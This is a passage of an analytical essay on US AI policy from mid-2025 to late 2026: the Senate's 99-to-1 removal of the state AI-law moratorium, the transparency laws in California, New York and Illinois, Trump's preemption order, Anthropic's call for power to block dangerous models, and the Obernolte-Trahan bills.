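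Suppose Tennessee accepted some of the new broadband money and then tried to enforce the ELVIS Act against a company whose program copies singers' voices. The state would point out that the exemption names voice rights. The company would reply that the burden test applies to everything on the list, and that a law written for AI burdens AI more than anything else. Tennessee might argue that the test applies only to the last item, common law. Arnold and Bullock thought this reading unlikely, partly because a comma separates the test from the list and partly because common law is general and seldom singles out AI.

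Under the text, the test was whether the burden was disproportionate to what was needed to "reasonably effectuate" the law's broader purposes. Tennessee could also have argued that its law passed this test, since a law against cloning voices can hardly work without burdening the software that clones them. A judge might have agreed, but Blackburn had negotiated the exemption so that Tennessee would not have to depend on a judge's decision.

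Other opponents attacked the compromise the next day. The AFL-CIO (2025), the largest American union federation, told senators that it was "dangerously worse" than the original, even though it would last half as long. Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) said it "fixes nothing". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called it "Section 230 on steroids" in a committee release, referring to the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

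### The vote of 1 July

The deal lasted about a day. Advocacy groups sent the Institute's analysis to Senate leaders on Monday 30 June, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. The right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office to try to change her mind. She withdrew from the deal that night, saying the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She told Axios (2025) that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal ones on children's safety and privacy.

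Blackburn then joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium. If every Democrat voted for the amendment, it would need four Republican votes to pass. Cruz initially thought he could still win, telling a reporter that "the night is young", but his support fell away within hours. He suggested accepting the amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, Axios reported.

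After 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted for removal, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against. Brown and O'Brien (2025) noted in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that Tillis opposed the wider budget bill. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that Tillis was voting against all amendments on principle. Neither explanation suggests that he voted this way to support the moratorium.

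Commentators disagreed about whether the 99 to 1 vote reflected broad opposition to the moratorium. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (Gross, 2025), took it as a sign of how unpopular unregulated AI was in both parties. Chilson said that Republican leaders knew they had lost and wanted a unanimous vote to reunite the party before it voted on the whole bill. In his account, which Mowshowitz accepted, the real contest had been very close.

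Chilson was probably right, although he had a reason to make his side's defeat look narrow. Cruz would hardly have voted against his own provision if the vote had reflected senators' actual opinions. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, also said that only hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. That night the reporter Diego Areas Munhoz counted three likely Republican opponents, one fewer than the amendment needed. The final tally is therefore poor evidence of how many senators disliked the moratorium.

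The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day.

### What defeated the moratorium

Blackburn's change of mind was the immediate cause of the 99 to 1 vote. She had been willing to accept a five-year moratorium if it spared laws protecting children and artists, but she withdrew her support when it became clear that it might not. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025), she gave those laws as her main reasons and cited the opposition of 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

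The count was so close that she could not have won alone. Republican senators had to go against a provision that their leaders and the White House supported. Opposition from Republican officials in their own states made that easier, because senators could not easily dismiss those officials as enemies of the president. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and a former press secretary to Trump, led the governors' letter. It praised the rest of the bill but rejected a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens", according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. More than 260 state legislators had also objected, and 40 attorneys general had called the proposal "irresponsible", according to StateScoop.

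Child-safety groups gave the moratorium's opponents powerful examples. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". The wider coalition included the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

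Distrust of large technology companies turned another part of the right against the moratorium. Davis urged Bannon's audience to call their senators about an "AI amnesty", and said he had texted Trump asking him to stay neutral. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, thought hostility to Big Tech was the "differentiating factor", according to the Associated Press's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. Trump's position stayed unclear. Cruz said the president had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) reported that Trump had never said anything specific about the ban in public. A clear public demand from him might well have kept the party united.

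By tying the moratorium to broadband money, Cruz kept it alive through June but gave rural states a new reason to oppose it. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) judged that this "backfired", because opponents could warn states that they might lose their internet grants. That is true, but without some link to spending, the provision would probably have failed the Byrd Rule and never reached a vote.

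There is no good evidence that Amodei's essay moved any votes. Blackburn does not mention it in her account. Transformer's day-by-day history credits the Institute for Law and AI, the campaign groups Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, and pressure from Bannon and Davis. The Associated Press mentions only in passing that "some tech companies" opposed the moratorium. The timing also counts against a large effect. Blackburn and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had criticised the provision by 6 June, and Blackburn still made her deal with Cruz more than three weeks after the essay appeared.

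Blackburn's final argument, that Congress should not block state laws before passing its own, resembles Amodei's, but many opponents of the ban were making it. In a letter dated the same day as Amodei's op-ed, California Democrats in the House complained of the lack of a "meaningful federal alternative" (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025).

The dangers Amodei had emphasised also played little part in the Senate's decision. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* observed that opponents hardly mentioned catastrophic risk. Transformer guessed that a moratorium covering only state laws against extreme risks would have passed. This can't be tested, but it fits with Blackburn having accepted a deal that didn't protect such laws.

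The essay may still have helped people who already opposed the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's list of ten opponents included a passage from it, and opponents could cite the head of a frontier developer against the claim that the whole industry needed the ban. Anthropic's private lobbying could also have had some influence, but Albergotti had predicted in May that it probably wouldn't make much difference, and none of the accounts of the vote names a senator whom the company persuaded.

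## State laws, federal preemption and Amodei's position since July 2025

After the Senate removed the moratorium, three states enacted laws much like the transparency standard Amodei had asked Congress for: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in 2026. By June 2026, Amodei thought such laws were no longer enough.

### Transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois

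California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state within 15 days about critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model in a way that injures someone. It may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

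Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before the governor signed it. The company still preferred a federal law, but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) repeated the argument in Amodei's op-ed that, without a law, developers could quietly drop their voluntary commitments as models became more capable. The framework Anthropic published to comply with SB 53 covers cyberattacks, which its July 2025 proposal had left out.

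New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same transparency rules, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also lets the state's Department of Financial Services write some rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also requires an independent firm to audit developers' compliance. The state has enacted the law, but the audits had not begun by July 2026. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had helped pass all three laws.

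So far the three laws look less like a patchwork than the moratorium's supporters had feared. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, found their transparency provisions "substantially identical". GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* suggested that many frontier developers would follow the strictest common standard everywhere, creating something close to a national rule. A patchwork could still develop if later states write different laws, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were also built around publishing a safety framework.

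A company can comply with these laws without revealing much. Bullock gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which met California's requirement with a minimal document that describes its precautions in general terms. Illinois's audits have a similar problem. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, and the law gives no agency explicit power to set detailed standards, so auditors may compete to cause developers the least trouble. Bullock thinks only the federal government has the staff and expertise to run a serious auditing system.

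### Preemption by executive order

On 11 December 2025, President Trump tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. In Executive Order 14365, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold part of the BEAD broadband money from states that had them. That part was the money left over after states had paid for building networks, so they stood to lose less than under the Senate's moratorium, which could have put whole grants at risk.

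The order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state AI laws. The theory was that a state law requiring an AI model to alter truthful answers forces its developer to deceive customers, which federal law forbids. The FTC proposed a policy statement on this in July 2026.

None of these measures can cancel a state law in the way an act of Congress can. An executive order is mainly an instruction to federal officials. The task force therefore has to persuade a court that a state law already conflicts with the Constitution or with a federal statute. Two Supreme Court cases about pork show how much difference a statute makes:

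- In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Court struck down a California law on the sale of certain pigs' meat. Congress had expressly barred states from adding to the federal rules for slaughterhouses, and the sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses.
- In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld California's ban on pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions. No federal statute stood in the way, and the pork producers failed to show that the ban violated the Constitution, even though most of its costs fell on farmers in other states.

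A federal lawsuit against SB 53 would look more like the second case. The law applies equally to developers inside and outside California, and Congress has passed no law on frontier AI that conflicts with it. The FTC theory would not help the challenge either, because SB 53 requires developers to publish information about their models, not to change the models' answers.

The funding threat is also open to legal challenge, because Congress decides what conditions come with federal money. A state could argue that the Commerce Department had invented a condition that Congress never approved, and had refused to approve in July 2025. An FTC policy statement only sets out how the agency reads the law, and a court can read it differently. A later president could also revoke the order in a day.

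The administration knew it needed a statute. Its framework of 20 March 2026 set out the law it wanted from Congress, and by June Trump was urging Congress to supersede state AI rules, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

Political pressure worked better than the legal threats in at least one state. In Utah, a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed a frontier AI bill in 2026. It died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia still went on to unseat a sitting state senator. But six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI.

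### Colorado replaces its AI Act

In May 2026, Colorado's legislature replaced the state law that the moratorium's supporters disliked most, the Colorado AI Act, before it had taken effect. Trump's order had singled out the act, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false results. Bullock describes the replacement, SB 189, as less onerous and friendlier to business.

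Federal pressure may have contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In August 2025, months before the order, legislators had already postponed the act from February to June 2026. Colorado had its own difficulties with the law. This is some evidence for Amodei's view that states could be left to act while Congress decided what to do, since a state can correct a law that proves too burdensome. It also lends some support to the moratorium's backers, who had said all along that the act was a mistake.

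### Amodei asks for the power to block models

Amodei published "Policy on the AI Exponential" on 10 June 2026. In it he wrote that the risks were now "clearly here" and called for binding regulation.

The main change was Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced in April. In a summary published alongside the essay, Anthropic wrote that Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals could use such a model to break into banks or power grids. Amodei expected biological risks to follow, and thought serious risks from AI acting on its own might come soon after.

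Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wanted a government body that could block a model before release or withdraw it afterwards, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. He limited this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also wanted safeguards against officials using the power to favour one company over another. He wrote that even stricter rules might be necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

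Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would apply to a company only if it met both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train. These are the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and 10^25 is ten trillion trillion of them.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

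Such a company would have to publish a report on its overall risk at least every six months, as well as the safety framework and system cards that Anthropic proposed in 2025. It would also have to hire an independent evaluator, which would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the company's most capable models, and publish its own opinion. This addresses a gap in the 2025 proposal, under which a developer that never looked for a problem had nothing to disclose.

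Anthropic was less definite about how the government should block a model, offering a set of options and suggesting that lawmakers could start with a lighter version. Under one option, a regulator could act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding by the developer or evaluator that a model posed a significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own judgment of the danger. That would make political abuse harder, but if the developer and the evaluator both missed a danger, the regulator could not act. The quality of the evaluators would matter a great deal, and Anthropic admits that a mature industry of them does not yet exist.

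The framework also sets a much stricter condition for preemption than Amodei had in 2025. Congress should override state laws only if it passes a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and then only on the functions that law covers, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. States would keep their laws on matters such as child safety and consumer protection, and a company that obeyed the federal rules could still be liable under state law.

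| | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must do | Publish how they test models and reduce risks | Also submit to independent evaluation, secure their models and report incidents |
| What government may do | Require disclosure | Block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks in four areas |
| When states should give way | When Congress passes a transparency standard | When Congress passes a law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework, and only on what that law covers |

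Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that Anthropic would again be accused of wanting strict rules to protect its own position. The accusation is stronger than it was in 2025, because regular outside evaluations and strong security cost more than publishing documents, and Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, could afford them more easily than a company just over the threshold. But Amodei was also asking for a power that the government could use against Anthropic's own products.

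On 12 June, two days after the essay appeared, the administration used export control law to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Bullock explains that in practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Congress had not designed export controls for this purpose, and the company had no proper chance to contest the decision first. Bullock was unsure whether the decision was wise, but he thought it showed why Congress needed to write a procedure into law. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, in November.

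### The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026

Jay Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium in 2025, spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preemption. He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who said that Mythos's abilities had persuaded her to act. In early June they released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which lawmakers use to collect criticism before they introduce a bill.

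Unlike the moratorium, Obernolte's draft would have replaced the state laws with a federal regime. He had wanted the states to stop before Congress legislated, but they had not. The draft would have required developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, in wording that Bullock says came almost verbatim from California's SB 53. Licensed outside organisations would have assessed the developers' precautions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, would have received $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules.

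In return, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group still thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Commentators disagreed about how much state law the draft would have displaced. Some thought it would displace only the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock thought it would displace more, because its definition of development included training a model, adjusting it and deciding whether it was safe to release. He expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in the slaughterhouse case.

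Idaho's law on chatbots and children is written to regulate the companies that operate chatbots. But if an operator can obey it only by retraining the underlying model, a court might decide that the law in effect regulates development, and block it. Bullock thought the draft might override many such child-safety laws. He was more confident that it would override Colorado's new SB 189 and a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

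He therefore called the draft the best federal plan yet for frontier AI but still opposed it. He worried more about laws that states had not yet written. If Congress blocked them and then failed to update its own rules, the country could be left with the safety standards of 2026 while AI became far more powerful. This is close to Amodei's objection to the moratorium, although three years is much shorter than ten.

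Members of both parties opposed the draft. A group of House Democrats working on AI said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called its preemption a non-starter, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Anthropic did not name the draft in its June proposals, but it wrote that the government should have authority to block dangerous models "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress". The draft was one of those proposals, so by Anthropic's own condition it was too weak to justify overriding state law.

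### The FRONTIER Act

Rep. Jay Obernolte and Trahan dropped most of the draft's other subjects and introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026, H.R. 9925), in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, with four cosponsors besides Trahan. One of the cosponsors, California Democrat Scott Peters, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the bill in a statement released by Obernolte's office.

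The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places more duties on larger companies. A developer that has earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. Once its revenue passes $5 billion and its spending reaches $10 billion over the same three years, a licensed organisation must also judge whether its precautions are good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. People could disagree widely about this, because someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could accept a very large risk.

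The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order would last up to 45 days, and the company could ask for a hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. No other official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model for this reason by any other route. If the bill had been law in June and the administration had believed Fable 5 posed a danger that serious, it would probably have had to use this procedure.

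Anthropic would have gained a right to a hearing, but a judge could not have reviewed the first order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional questions. By contrast, one of the safeguards in Anthropic's framework requires the regulator to go to court before it can impose a penalty.

The bill's preemption is much narrower than the draft's. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk: public disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. They could still protect children, enforce general laws and regulate businesses that use AI. A Colorado law on hiring software would be largely safe from preemption, at least in what it requires of employers.

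The bill is more likely to preempt the laws in California, New York and Illinois, because they deal mostly with those three areas. The word "new" could mean any obligation that federal law does not already impose, or only obligations that states create after the bill passes. But under the bill, states may not "adopt or enforce" such laws, which suggests that it would preempt existing ones too. This part of the bill has no expiry date, whereas the draft's preemption would have ended after three years.

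On a strict reading, the bill does not meet the condition for preemption that Anthropic set out in its framework six weeks earlier. It comes close on preemption itself, because it overrides state law only on the subjects it regulates. It also lets the government block models, and in one respect this power is broader than Anthropic proposed, because the Secretary could act on the department's own assessment. The bill falls short elsewhere. Its computing threshold is ten times higher than Anthropic's, and it doesn't list automated AI research as a risk. It also reserves the full independent assessment for companies that average about $1.7 billion a year in revenue, more than three times Anthropic's figure.

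The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, who had helped defeat the moratorium, proposed her own framework in the autumn. Writing for the Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it overrode state laws.

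### Floor preemption and the midterm elections

In November 2026, Trahan proposed floor preemption, under which a federal law overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. If Congress required one safety audit a year, for example, a state could still require two. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would forbid the state from requiring the second audit.

Floor preemption would address Bullock's worry about freezing the rules of 2026, because states could add to them as AI improved. It would do much less for companies that want a single national rule, since the strictest state could still set the rules for everyone. It also leaves states more room than Anthropic asked for in June, because Anthropic would let a strong enough federal law replace state rules on the same subject, including stricter ones.

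Trahan's party is now in a better position to insist on it, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Republicans will then no longer be able to pass a moratorium through budget reconciliation, as they tried in 2025. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse.

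Democrats can't simply pass their own version either. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who wants Congress to override state AI laws, can veto a bill that leaves the stricter ones in place.
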